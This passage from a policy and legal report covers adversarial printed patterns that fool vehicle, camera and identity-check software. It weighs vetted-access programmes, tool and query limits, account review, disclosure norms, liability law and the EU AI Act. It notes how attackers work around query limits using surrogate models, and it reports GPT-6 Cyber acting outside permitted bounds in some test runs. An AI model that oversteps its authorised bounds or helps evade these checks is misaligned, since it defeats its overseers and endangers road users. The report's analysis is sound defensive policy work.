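Individual applicants must have a government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. The fraudsters in China and California got past this kind of remote identity check, so the vetting relies in part on a technology whose weaknesses approved applicants might study.

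Strict safeguards have already hindered legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders met high refusal rates across the leading models. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* said that staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could not use frontier models while responding to a security incident. He thought that the Blue tier solved this problem. If companies extended these safeguards to perception attacks without a quick way for testers to get access, a perception engineer who urgently needs to find out why cars are braking at a certain junction could face a similar delay.

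Vetted-access programmes may be irrelevant to this misuse at present, because they relax safeguards that are triggered by software attacks. If a request for an odd stop sign doesn't trigger those safeguards, neither the attacker nor the tester has any reason to apply for access.

### Limits on tools and queries

An agent can do only what its tools allow. A company that hosts an agent framework could restrict which detectors the agent may run, or let it contact only a test rig that the user has registered. The expert in Infosecurity Magazine considers such controls more important than a model's refusals. He wants organisations to see what an agent is doing and what it can reach, and to isolate it so that a mistake doesn't spread.

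OpenAI has built some of this into GPT-6 Cyber, the model it released to selected Red customers in November 2026. Requests must come from approved networks by default, and software checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. In tests without the usual safety instructions, the model acted outside its permitted bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. This is a large improvement for honest testers, who don't want an agent to move from the test track's camera to a working one, but it doesn't protect against a user who lies about their purpose.

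Tool limits also depend on who runs the framework. On a hosted service, the company decides which tools the agent can use. People who run a published framework on their own computers choose the tools themselves, and the company that provides the language model sees only the text and images the framework sends it.

Limits on queries to the target are better supported, because several experiments recorded how many queries an attack needed. A limit of 1,000 would have stopped the driving-model patches by Fernandez and colleagues, which took about 6,000 queries each, but not the winners of the phishing contest, who needed 320. These comparisons apply a hypothetical limit to old results, and a search designed to use few queries might succeed within the limit.

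Only the operator of the target can count these queries reliably. A bank can limit attempts at its identity check, and a company that sells access to a vision-language model can watch for a customer who submits thousands of slightly different pictures of one sign. Query limits don't protect a camera on a pole, which takes no queries, or stop an attacker who works on a surrogate model and doesn't query the target until the printed pattern is in place. They hinder testers only slightly, because a manufacturer runs its own model directly and needs no exemption, and an outside researcher can ask for a higher limit.

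### Logs and account review

Companies also look for misuse after it happens. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes using automated systems and human reviewers. Anthropic can warn users, slow their access or close their accounts. It also requires most members of its verification programme to let it retain their data. OpenAI uses automated analysis and human review to find biological misuse, including through the image generator, and suspends some accounts when it detects a continuing pattern.

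Such reviews are likely to miss misuse that the reviewers aren't looking for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains eight case studies: three on scams, four on covert influence operations and one on what OpenAI calls virtual targeting. None of their titles mentions a perception attack. Perhaps nobody tried one, but an attempt would consist of harmless-looking pictures of signs or shirts, which a reviewer searching for fraud and propaganda would have no reason to examine closely.

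Review works best on repeated behaviour. A seller who makes thousands of patterns leaves a long record, as does an agent that sends the same junction to a language model 200 times, but a vandal with one picture leaves almost no record. No provider would have seen Bill Swearingen's 31 million trials either, because he ran the detectors himself, although he used AI to help write the program.

Logs could still help an investigation. If police recover a false sign, the company could search its stored pictures for a match and identify the account. It would have to keep pictures for months, and the archive would also name everyone who had asked for a shirt that hides the wearer from cameras. Protesters would have good reason to fear such a list, even if the company compiled it to catch vandals.

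### Withholding findings

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took a different approach to another dual-use problem. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They are also strengthening their safeguards to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

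Secrecy is useful here because it gives organisations time to switch to an existing fix, NIST's post-quantum standards. These rest on different mathematics, so the weaknesses don't affect them. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Researchers have been publishing printed attacks on detectors since 2018, in several cases with code. Manufacturers still have no ready-to-install standard detector that resists all of these attacks. Withholding the general method now would mostly inconvenience newcomers to the field, including those who want to build defences.

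Withholding specific details makes more sense. Wang and colleagues did this when they published their methods without revealing which car had failed. An attacker who reads their paper learns that one of several car models is vulnerable, but would still have to find out which. AI companies could apply the same distinction by allowing work on public detectors and asking for authorisation when a user wants a pattern for a named product that is in service. This would catch only users who name the product. The joint statement announces measures but reports no results, so it offers no evidence on how well such a rule works.

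The companies don't expect secrecy to last long. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and write that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Models and code outside these controls

Most of these safeguards work only on a service that a company controls, because no company can add a filter to a downloaded copy or recall it. Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF, which produced many of the images in the published experiments, are open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The usual surrogate detectors are also open-weight. Burbano and colleagues released their search code, and the file with AngleRoCL's trained word works in a downloaded generator.

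Open-weight language models have the same problem. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of such models is narrowing its capability gap with the United States. Some security researchers complain that the limits on the Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

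The objection is stronger for image generators than for agents. Stable Diffusion 2 was good enough for Sato's experiment, so a filter on a newer commercial generator doesn't delay an attacker who is satisfied with those results. For work that takes a capable agent, such as adapting published code to a new detector, a commercial model may still be noticeably better, in which case losing access to it would hinder the attacker.

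Supporters reply that safeguards don't have to stop everyone. Downloading a model, finding suitable hardware and repairing a broken installation take patience, and a person acting on a whim may give up. In the earlier hypothetical count, software enabled 20% of willing people to attempt an attack. If safeguards on commercial services cut that share to 5%, attempts would fall from 2,000 to 500 and successes from 100 to 25.

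That reduction would be worthwhile, but it has to be weighed against any loss of testing. Suppose that without the safeguards, outside researchers would have found a weakness whose repair halved the success rate to 2.5%. The 2,000 attempts would then have produced 50 successes, still more than the 25 with the safeguards. If the safeguards had cut the share only to 12%, there would have been 60 successes, and the public would have been better off without them. In practice, the loss of testing may be small for manufacturers, who can run open-weight generators against their own detectors, and larger for independent researchers with little money or computing power.

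The case for deterrence is weaker for two further reasons. First, the added effort discourages people who make adversarial patterns, but customers who buy finished ones never encounter a filter. Second, casual vandals are the easiest attackers to deter, but they are also the most likely to be satisfied with putting a bag over the sign. If a vandal does that instead of using an image generator, the safeguard has prevented an adversarial attack without making the junction safer. Deterrence is more valuable against people whose aims require more than a crude method, but they are also more likely to persist.

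Researchers could measure how many people give up. The trial with novices could include one group with a commercial service and its normal safeguards, and another with only open-weight models and published code. Researchers would record how many in each group finish a pattern, how long they take and at which step the others stop. Participants should keep their payment if they quit, because people who are paid to persist would make the safeguards look weaker than they are against someone making a casual attempt.

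## The law on attackers and on security researchers

Lawmakers wrote computer-crime statutes with break-ins in mind, so it is unclear whether they cover someone who tapes a printed pattern to a stop sign and causes a car to misread it. That person never logs in to anything, and the car is running the software its manufacturer installed. A rule broad enough to cover this act could also cover a protester who wears make-up to evade face recognition or a researcher who tests a perception system.

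### Tricking and hacking

Two offences in the main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), might apply. One is obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The other is knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation.

Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, applied the statute to hypothetical cases. In one, the founder of a driverless-car company learns how to deface a stop sign so that cars speed up instead of stopping. He takes his own fleet off the road and defaces signs near a competitor's plant, and someone is injured. In another, a shoplifter wears make-up that causes a shop's face-recognition cameras to misidentify her, though the staff would still recognize her.

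The founder could arguably be convicted under the CFAA. The sign sent false information to the car, and people got hurt. If he had caused the same crash by altering the car's software, the Act would almost certainly apply. Courts have read "transmission" broadly when public safety was at stake, and in *United States v. Mitra* the term covered a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system. But the founder did not bypass any security measure, and it is hard to describe paint on a sign as a transmission. In *United States v. Kane*, a court refused to apply the Act to a gambler who had found a sequence of buttons that made a poker machine pay out.

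Calo and colleagues think both readings are defensible, but they worry that the reasoning behind a conviction would also apply to the shoplifter. Physical harm can't separate the two cases, because a tricked car doesn't always hurt anyone, and the Act doesn't require harm if the computer belongs to the government and is used for security. Wearing the make-up at an airport to avoid government cameras could then be a federal offence. The Act also punishes attempts, so a court might have to decide whether defacing a sign is an attempt to attack every passing car, including those with a human driver.

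### Access and damage after *Van Buren*

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) sorts eight kinds of attack by the offences they might involve. It assumes the target is a paid image-recognition service with terms of use based on Google's. At the time, US federal appeals courts were split four to three on whether a user who breaks such terms "exceeds authorized access".

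| Attack | Access offence, broad reading | Access offence, narrow reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling the model with an altered input | No | No | No |
| Copying the model through queries | Possible | No | No |
| Poisoning the training data | Possible | No | Yes |
| Tampering with a model while someone downloads it | Yes | Yes | Possible |

In 2021 the Supreme Court chose the narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted. The case concerned a police officer who took money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. An attacker who queries a public service to build a surrogate model therefore probably commits no access offence, though the Court left open whether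 a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

The ruling didn't settle the damage offence, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers printed attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that a fooled system isn't damaged, because nobody has deleted or corrupted anything and the system remains as usable as before. An earlier paper led by Siva Kumar, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), suggested instead that prosecutors could treat an altered image as code, since the computer converts it to code, and treat the resulting loss as damage.

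The 2020 view seems right for a detector that misreads a few frames. It is less convincing for a car that keeps a false sign in memory, because the Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, and the car's stored data is false. No court appears to have ruled on either situation. Participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) thought it too early to call for comprehensive legislation on liability for weaknesses in AI systems.

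### Britain and the European Union

As written, Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits a printed attack better. Its access offence raises the same difficulty as the American one, but section 3 does not require the offender to gain access. It applies to anyone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows the act is unauthorised, and intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment is enough.

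The doubtful element is authorisation. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had flooded his former employer with emails. The High Court reasoned that the owner of a mail system consents to ordinary messages but not to messages sent to disrupt it. By analogy, a shop that films its customers consents to their ordinary clothes, but perhaps not to a shirt designed to defeat the camera's software. That reading would criminalise protesters who wore such a shirt as well as burglars, which Parliament is very unlikely to have intended in 1990.

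The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems is narrower. Member states must punish illegal access if the offender infringes a security measure. They must punish interference if it seriously hinders or interrupts a system by inputting, altering or deleting computer data. A car that misses one sign keeps working, and a printed pattern becomes computer data only when the camera photographs it, so the directive probably doesn't oblige governments to criminalise most printed attacks. National law can go further.

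### Offences that fit more easily

Prosecutors rarely need any of this when someone targets a road. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to put something on a road or interfere with a traffic sign, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. A pattern that only software misreads looks harmless to a passer-by, but the court must also consider what the accused knew, so a person who knew what it does to cars can't rely on its appearance.

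Florida, like many US states, prohibits defacing official signs and displaying signs that imitate or resemble them. Putting a sticker on a real stop sign so that cars fail to detect it is plainly defacement. The law is harder to apply to false signs. Most people whom Sato and colleagues asked did not see a real stop sign in the altered images that detectors identified as stop signs, so it is unclear whether such images resemble one under the law. A prosecutor might prefer a charge based on the danger to road users.

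Britain's Fraud Act 2006 already covers false representations submitted to a device, with or without human intervention. A fraudster who shows a bank's identity check somebody else's face commits fraud even if no employee looks at the picture.

These offences apply equally to a bag over a stop sign and a computed pattern, which is sensible because the danger is the same. They do not cover a person who merely avoids being recognised by a surveillance camera, since that person endangers nobody and takes no money. A legislature that wants to punish this has to create a new offence, as Florida has done for number plates.

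### Florida's plate law

The Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) took effect on 1 October 2025. It raised the penalty for the existing offence of interfering with the reading, detection or recording of a license plate by putting material "onto or around" it. It also created offences for "license plate obscuring devices", which it defines as manual, electronic or mechanical devices designed or adapted to be installed on a vehicle to hide the plate or interfere with recording it.

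| Conduct | Maximum jail term | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly putting interfering material on or around a plate | 60 days | $500 |
| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | 60 days | $500 |
| Making, selling or distributing one | 1 year | $1,000 |
| Using one to help commit a crime or avoid arrest for it | 5 years | $5,000 |

Police mostly applied the law to ordinary drivers. By March 2026 they had ticketed about 1,000 people, according to the Miami Herald's *Is your license plate frame illegal?* (2026). Police in Davie arrested Demarquize Dawson because the frame on his rental car partly covered the first letter of "Sunshine State". They later apologised, and the legal service Ticket Toro sued to have the older offence struck down as too vague, according to Jalopnik's *Lawsuit Seeks To Strike Down Florida License Plate Frame Ban*.

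In a state memo meant to limit the confusion, *Obscured License Plates*, Kerner (2025) told police that a frame was allowed if it left the number and the registration sticker visible. But the memo interpreted the new device offence, and the older offence still covered "any feature or detail" of the plate. The legislature then added the exemption for frames to both offences in Laws of Florida's *Ch. 2026-39* (2026). The change took effect on 1 October 2026, as WFTV's *These new Florida laws are now in effect* (2026) reports.

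In January 2026, police in Altamonte Springs issued a criminal citation for a plate cover that the driver could close by remote control, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Police stop driver in Altamonte Springs for using remote-controlled license plate cover* (2026). The legislature presumably had this sort of device in mind. None of these reported cases involved a pattern designed to fool software.

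Benn Jordan's plate sticker would probably still be illegal in Florida. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) notes that the law also covers interference with recording systems, even if people can read the plate. A prosecution would be weakest on the word "record", because the camera does photograph a legible plate and the failure occurs afterwards in the software, so the word "detectability" fits better. The 2026 exemption covers only frames and borders, so it doesn't apply to the sticker. Louis Rossmann, who campaigns for the right to repair, objects that Florida has in effect criminalised tools for challenging surveillance even when nobody uses them in a crime.

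A patterned wrap isn't a plate-obscuring device if it leaves the plate untouched and its purpose is to hide the car. A prosecutor could argue that vinyl on the bumper is material "around" the plate, and that a camera that never detects the car never reads its number. That would be a very broad reading of the text, and Auto.cz treats such wraps as legal in the United States for now. A shirt falls outside the device offence because nobody installs it on a vehicle. The patterned neck gaiters that Bill Swearingen sells carry more legal risk if worn over the face, since some US states restrict masks in public.

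### The person who typed the request

Criminal liability usually depends on what people did and what they intended or knew, and seldom on how much skill it took. Someone who puts up a false sign at a junction is as liable as an expert would be, even if they made the sign with an image generator or bought it from someone else. The software can't share the liability because it isn't a legal person.

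Automation affects the proof of intent. A person who used a generator can sometimes plausibly claim to have made an adversarial pattern by accident, while an expert who spent weeks computing one against a detector can't. Two of the prints that a Tesla displayed as stop signs came from Google Duet, although nobody had asked it to change anything. An artist who hung such a picture facing a road would lack the intent that the CFAA's damage offence requires. But a guilty user may have typed the purpose into a request, and a record of that is better evidence of intent than a specialist's code.

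Agents make cases of recklessness more common. Suppose a man asks an agent for a way to slow the traffic outside his house, and it designs a picture for him to hang on the fence. If he suspects that the picture may confuse cars and hangs it anyway, he is reckless. Recklessness is enough under section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act. The CFAA covers reckless damage only if the offender also accessed the computer without authorisation, so he would probably not be liable under it. Any charge he faced would probably be under state law, for an offence such as reckless endangerment.

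The tool Scarecrow lets drivers generate a license plate pattern and print it at home. If the print counts as an obscuring device under Florida law, a driver who makes his own has manufactured it and faces up to a year in jail, while a driver who buys the same print from a shop faces up to 60 days. The legislature presumably meant the higher penalty for businesses, but it could also apply to drivers who use automated tools to make their own.

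### Sellers of patterns

A seller who doesn't know what a buyer plans is not normally an accomplice to the buyer's crime. Selling a thousand patterned hoodies is therefore hard to prosecute under general rules, even if burglars will probably wear some of them. Specific offences are easier to prove. In Florida, the seller of a licence-plate device can be convicted on the device's purpose alone, whatever the buyer does with it. In Britain, it is an offence to supply an article believing that it is likely to be used in a computer crime. The EU directive covers programs designed or adapted primarily for such crimes, but only if the supplier intends that use.

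Under the British and European rules, someone who sells clothing with the pattern has helped with a computer crime only if wearing it is one, which is unsettled. The British test is also awkward for people who publish attack software, because a researcher may release code for defenders while realistically believing that somebody will misuse it.

### What researchers risk

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has no exception for research, and it allows companies to sue as well as prosecutors to bring charges. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that broad terms of use deter researchers but not attackers, who ignore them. *Van Buren* removed much of the legal threat behind such terms in the United States, and the remaining risk depends on what a researcher does.

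| Research step | Main legal exposure in the United States |
|---|---|
| Computing a pattern on a public detector | Little |
| Showing a print to one's own car on a closed site | Little |
| Sending altered images to a paid service against its terms | Loss of the account, possibly a contract claim |
| Extracting a model from a camera's firmware | Copyright rules on digital locks, licence terms |
| Taping a pattern to a sign on a public road | Sign and traffic offences |

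Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy not to charge people for good-faith security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the policy's definition, which requires researchers to test solely in good faith, avoid harm to the public and use the results mainly to improve security. The policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't stop a company from suing.

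Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, which companies have imposed without warning or a chance to appeal. The company could let universities or non-profit organisations decide who qualifies, or at least explain suspensions and hear appeals. They consider existing access programmes a poor substitute because admission can depend on knowing somebody at the company. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made this case to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

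Some companies now offer researchers protection. IBM (2025) uses almost the same definition as the Justice Department, but also requires research to avoid harming IBM. A broad reading of this condition could exclude findings that embarrass the company. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that other organisations can adopt. According to CyberScoop, it covers AI safety research and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security flaws.

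These promises give limited protection to researchers who test printed attacks. An AI company can give up its own claims against a researcher who makes patches with its image generator, but it can't give up the claims of the manufacturer whose car the patches fool, and no company can excuse a traffic offence. The Justice Department's and IBM's definitions also begin with "accessing a computer", which a person holding up a poster arguably doesn't do. Testing on a private site protects researchers better, and most of the teams that tested printed signs did so or kept the signs out of drivers' view.

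Calo and colleagues recommended that lawmakers clarify the CFAA and exempt research into the resilience of AI systems. A statutory exemption would protect researchers from both private lawsuits and prosecution, which neither the department's policy nor one company's promise can do.

### A flaw without an owner

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the product's maintainer, agree on a deadline, often about 90 days away, and publish once a fix is available or the deadline passes. This has worked for some machine-learning products. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe how two researchers copied the model behind Proofpoint's email filter and used the copy to write messages that got past the filter. The flaw became the first in a machine-learning system to enter the US National Vulnerability Database.

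The disclosure procedure depends on someone owning the flawed system and being able to fix it. Wang and colleagues could report a weakness in one car to its manufacturer. But the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that coordinates reports of software flaws, has also warned that classifiers trained by gradient descent are vulnerable to arbitrary misclassification. Most modern perception systems are trained this way, so there is no single company to notify and no patch to wait for. A public detector is an intermediate case, because its maintainers may be easy to find but don't know which cameras contain a copy and can't update them.

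A researcher could notify every manufacturer likely to be affected, but each additional company makes a leak more likely. If 30 companies receive the report and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%. Notifying only the largest companies reduces that risk but leaves the customers of smaller ones exposed when the paper comes out.

There is also no agreed rule on what to publish. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers differ on whether to warn companies before publishing and whether to release their methods at all. Some share sensitive results only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce and delays public knowledge of the flaw.

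### Publishing code and patterns

Published work on perception attacks shows the same variety.

| Work | Made available | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, printed stop signs | Attack code | |
| Burbano and colleagues, written signs | Search code | |
| Three hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt | Papers | Code |
| Wang and colleagues, tests on cars | Methods and results | Which car failed |
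| Swearingen, patterned clothing | Finished patterns, for sale | His strongest patterns |

Openness lets other researchers check results. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the three hiding attacks with help from the attacks' inventors. Without that help, nobody could have told whether the failures on real cars came from the attacks themselves or from mistakes in rebuilding them. Bad defences can also go undetected when their code is missing or broken, because other researchers can't test them.

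Delaying release is easiest to justify for a finished pattern that works on a named product, since anyone with a printer can use it and the file adds little to what other researchers can learn from the method.

Holding back only the code is harder to justify than it used to be. Suppose a manufacturer needs twelve months to retrain its detector and update its cars. Withholding the code delays misuse by three months if a specialist needs that long to rebuild the attack from the paper, but by only a week if a coding agent can do it that fast. A team that wants to give the manufacturer the full year therefore has to hold back the method too, which leaves other manufacturers and their customers uninformed.

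## The duties of developers and deployers

Police may never find the person who put up a false road sign, and if they do, he may be unable to pay damages. Someone hurt by a car that braked for the sign will therefore look for another defendant. The candidates are the separate companies that developed the car's perception system, the image generator that drew the sign, and the agent framework that ran the generator, along with the deployer that put the car into service, such as a taxi company. Each has different duties, and lawmakers wrote most of the rules without printed adversarial patterns in mind.

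### Adversarial examples in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is an exception, because it names adversarial examples. Article 15(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

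The words "where appropriate" leave it largely unclear when a developer must add a defence. No known defence stops every printed patch, so the article can hardly require immunity. It also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and hardening a model usually makes it somewhat less accurate, so a developer could argue that a particular defence would do more harm than good. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies legal problems in the article and examines how hard it is to apply in light of machine-learning research. Technical standards should eventually resolve some of these questions, but they are behind schedule.

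The delay is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as face recognition in public places, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of certain regulated products. A system model already on sale by the relevant date stays exempt, including new units, until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If regulators treated retraining a detector against adversarial patches as a significant change, a developer could keep its exemption from Article 15 by leaving the weakness in place.

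Many perception systems are not high-risk under the Act. It lists software that picks faces out of a crowd as high-risk, but not software that only confirms a customer's identity. Cameras that only detect vehicles or read number plates probably aren't high-risk either. The Act will therefore require police face recognition to withstand clothing with adversarial patterns. It will not require a bank's identity check to withstand attacks by fraudsters, although they have the most to gain from automation.

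Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties than developers. They must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties don't require a police force to test its cameras against shirts printed with adversarial patterns. If the developer's instructions mentioned this weakness, the force would at least know what to look for.

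### Why cars follow other rules

Article 15 of the AI Act mostly doesn't apply directly to a car's perception system, even though the system can endanger people. Before a manufacturer may sell a car model in Europe, an authority must approve it under vehicle legislation, which the Act lists in Section B of its first annex. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in products covered by Section B. The European Union's amending regulation says that vehicle law and the other Section B laws will "in due course" include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Until then, the main security rules for cars are in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from UNECE, the UN body that harmonises vehicle standards.

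Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to run a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. For each vehicle type, the carmaker must assess the risks, add proportionate protections and test them before approval. It must then watch for new attacks, deal with serious weaknesses within a reasonable time and report to the authority at least once a year. The vehicle must also record enough data for investigators to analyse an attack.

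Annex 5 lists threats that every carmaker must consider, but a printed pattern isn't among them. The closest entries are interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. For the second, the annex gives the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor and suggests preventing unauthorised access, which wouldn't protect against a poster on a fence. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, but as a protection against falsified driving data, such as mileage.

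A carmaker would be wrong to treat printed patterns as outside the regulation, because the risk assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk", and if the listed protections are insufficient, the carmaker has to find another. Regulators at a 2022 workshop warned against treating the annex as a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022). But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats" to electrical or electronic components, and it is unclear whether a picture is a cyber threat, much as it is unclear whether tricking a robot is hacking. An authority could reasonably accept a carmaker's judgment, in its risk assessment, that printed patterns are too rare to justify much expense.

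The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval. A camera software supplier has no direct duty under the regulation, so the carmaker has to set the supplier's security requirements by contract.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully driverless vehicles, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. Under this approach, too, much depends on whether the manufacturer thinks of printed patterns and whether the authority asks about them.

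The United States has no equivalent approval. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Safety rules apply before a product goes on sale. If the product later injures somebody, product liability law determines who pays. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, before a correction in May). Cars sold earlier remain under the old rules, although a software update that substantially modifies a car can make it count as newly placed on the market.

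An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Three features of the directive matter for perception attacks.

Software is now a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), whether it runs in a car or in the cloud. According to the directive's preamble, the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information, such as the content of a picture file, does not count as a product, but instructions for a 3D printer do because they control a machine.

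Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective. The general test is whether the product provides the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", and courts must consider any safety-relevant security requirements.

A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a product defect also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of an outsider who exploits a security weakness. The manufacturer therefore can't tell the injured person to collect part of her compensation from whoever put up the adversarial sign.

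This last rule helps the injured person only after she has proved a defect, which the parties will dispute. A carmaker could compare a printed pattern to a cut brake line, since nobody thinks a car is defective because it fails after sabotage. The injured person could reply that nobody touched the car. The pattern was a picture beside a public road, which every car has to deal with, and a human driver would have ignored it. Her argument seems stronger when the pattern is a plain picture that many detectors misread, and weaker when an attacker spent months tailoring it to one model of car. If so, carmakers are most likely to be liable for attacks that are easy to make with public tools.

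Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. This defence would be hard to use here, because researchers have published printed attacks on detectors since 2018. Manufacturers also remain responsible for software they can still update, including when they fail to provide an update needed for safety. The law firm Freshfields links this liability to new EU guidance on when a company must fix a known weakness immediately and when it may wait. A researcher's private report to a carmaker could later be used as evidence against the company.

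The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It excludes purely financial losses, so a bank that pays out to a fraudster has no claim under it. The directive does take into account whether a protective product failed in its purpose. Even so, a burglary victim whose security camera missed a man in a patterned shirt would have trouble claiming for a stolen television, because it was neither damaged nor destroyed.

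### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American liability law varies from state to state, but an injured person can usually bring two kinds of claim. For negligence, she has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison. A defendant is negligent if he omits a precaution when

B < P · L

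where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only part of the harm, the right-hand side includes only that part.

Courts seldom calculate this literally, but the formula shows how automation could change a carmaker's duty. In the earlier hypothetical, 0.5 attacks succeeded when only specialists could attack, and 100 succeeded when software computed the pattern. Suppose that one success in 20 injures somebody, that an injury costs $1 million, and that a $1 million software change would halve the success rate. With specialists only, the change prevents $12,500 of harm, and a carmaker can reasonably leave it out. With automated tools, the same change to the same car prevents $2.5 million of harm, and leaving it out is negligent.

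The second claim is that the product had a defective design. Some states judge the design by what consumers expect, but many require proof of a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. The alternative-design test is close to the negligence test, although the law often calls it strict liability. The injured person would need an expert to show, for example, that the car should have waited for a second detection before it braked. The carmaker could answer that waiting also makes the car more likely to miss a real sign under attack.

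The carmaker could also blame the person who put up the sign. American courts sometimes treat a stranger's deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. They generally do not if the risk of that crime was the reason for taking care. Every published attack makes it harder for a carmaker to argue that it could not have foreseen one.

The larger difference from Europe is how much the carmaker pays. Many US states divide the loss by share of blame, and some make each defendant pay only their own share. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot and the driver responsible for the rest, so Tesla owed a third of the compensatory damages, as well as punitive damages. Suppose a passenger loses $200,000 and a jury assigns 80% of the blame to the person who put up a sign and 20% to the carmaker. If that person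 has no money and each defendant pays only their own share, the passenger receives $40,000. Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective car would owe the passenger the full amount and could try to recover some of it from the person who put up the sign.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has not adopted the EU directive. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, has to take responsibility for how a self-driving car behaves before the government authorises the car to drive itself. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives. A service with nobody in that seat needs a licensed operator. The government has aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

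The Act requires safety principles under which self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard suits adversarial attacks well because these attacks, by definition, would not fool a person. A car that misses a stop sign because of a printed patch does worse than a careful driver, who would still stop, whereas both would miss a sign with a bag over it. However, the standard concerns overall safety, so a car that is very good at avoiding ordinary collisions could meet it despite a weakness to rare patterns.

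The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first for injuries when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer or the person who put up an adversarial sign. An injured passenger doesn't have to show why the car's detector failed. The insurer has to do that, and it can hire experts and may have seen similar claims. The law does not cover driver-assistance systems, in which a human is still driving.

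### What the law asks of toolmakers

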